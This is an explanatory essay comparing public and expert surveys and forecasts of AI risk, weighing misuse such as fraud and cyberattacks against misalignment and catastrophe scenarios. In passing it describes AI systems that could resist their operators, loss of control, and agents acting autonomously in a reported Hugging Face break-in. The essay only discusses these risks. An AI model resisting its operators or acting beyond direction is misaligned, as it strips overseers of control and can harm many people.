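*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience, meaning some inner life of their own, would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Respondents could agree without expecting anyone to build such systems.

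In the newest comparison, from May and June 2026, the public expected less harm than the experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that members of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from AI experts and 70% from superforecasters. This 35% is an estimated probability, not a share of people like the 35% in Pew's results.

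The low threshold may explain the reversal. Forecasters were mostly thinking of infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, while the public may have had something more dramatic in mind. If so, the public mainly underestimated ordinary accidents and cyberattacks, not a machine takeover.

### Who is closer to the truth?

People who think the public has its priorities right can point to the harm that misuse already does. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, twice as much as in 2022, although not all of these crimes involved AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) surveyed a representative sample of the UK public. Two thirds had experienced AI-generated harms such as false information, fraud and deepfakes, according to *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025) by ITI, a British association of translators and interpreters.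 Those experiences could range from seeing a fake video to losing one's savings.

Many experts share these priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their AI researchers' answers with those of the British public in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. When selecting negative effects of AI from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in the UK gave broadly similar answers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

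Experts who study AI risks are more divided. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Misuse was prominent among the choices, but no risk came close to a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities, a category that covers both misuse and misalignment, had 21.6%.

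The opposing argument is that past harm is a poor guide to a danger that depends on how capable AI becomes. A system too weak to resist its operators gives us little information about one that could resist them, so the absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence of safety. On this view, it is a mistake to set priorities by the number of frauds committed with AI so far.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert thought an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Experts attributed to AI about 30% of the total risk of a catastrophe that deadly this century if progress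 is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid.

People who emphasise misuse can reasonably reply that it also grows as AI becomes more capable. The same experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The catastrophe forecasts also include misuse, so the fivefold increase might come mostly from better-equipped terrorists.

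Someone worried about misalignment could answer that the forecasts still show that current harms can be a misleading guide to future danger. Forecasters expected rapid AI progress to raise cybercrime losses by about half but to multiply the risk of catastrophe by five, so a government that judged the danger only by fraud statistics would miss the larger change. This is a strong argument for preparing for catastrophes, but it doesn't settle whether to prepare for terrorists or for misaligned AI.

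The two sides also disagree about whether there would be a warning. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, responding to visible harms is a sensible way to prepare for worse ones, provided the early harms resemble the later ones. A wave of scams might lead banks to check callers' identities more carefully, but that would not help control a misaligned agent. The Hugging Face break-in was a more useful warning because the agents acted without step-by-step direction.

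The German comparison also counts against the claim that the public overlooks autonomous AI, because ordinary people considered loss of control more likely than the experts did. The claim makes more sense when the public is compared with safety researchers, but then it applies to many machine-learning researchers too. Much of the dispute is therefore among experts, so asking whether the public agrees with "the experts" can't settle it.

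It is also unclear how far to trust experts' forecasts. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which experts predicted the future only slightly better than laypeople. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about threats including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters tend to put the risk of extinction from AI much lower than AI experts do, and their similar records give little reason to prefer either estimate. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence that someone's fifty-year forecasts are right.

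Both groups may also be biased. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts might play down risks that their own work creates and that voters might exaggerate the risks of emotive subjects such as terrorism, but they could not tell which had happened. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make experts more trusting, but people who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them.

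The harm AI has done so far supports the public's emphasis on misuse, since fraud and fake content have affected far more people than runaway agents have. Whether misuse or misalignment is more likely to cause a future catastrophe remains unresolved, partly because forecasters have given separate probabilities for slow and rapid AI progress but not for these two causes. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys experts, superforecasters and the public together. Asking all three groups to divide the risk of catastrophe by cause in each scenario could show whether they expect misalignment to account for a larger share of it as AI becomes more capable.
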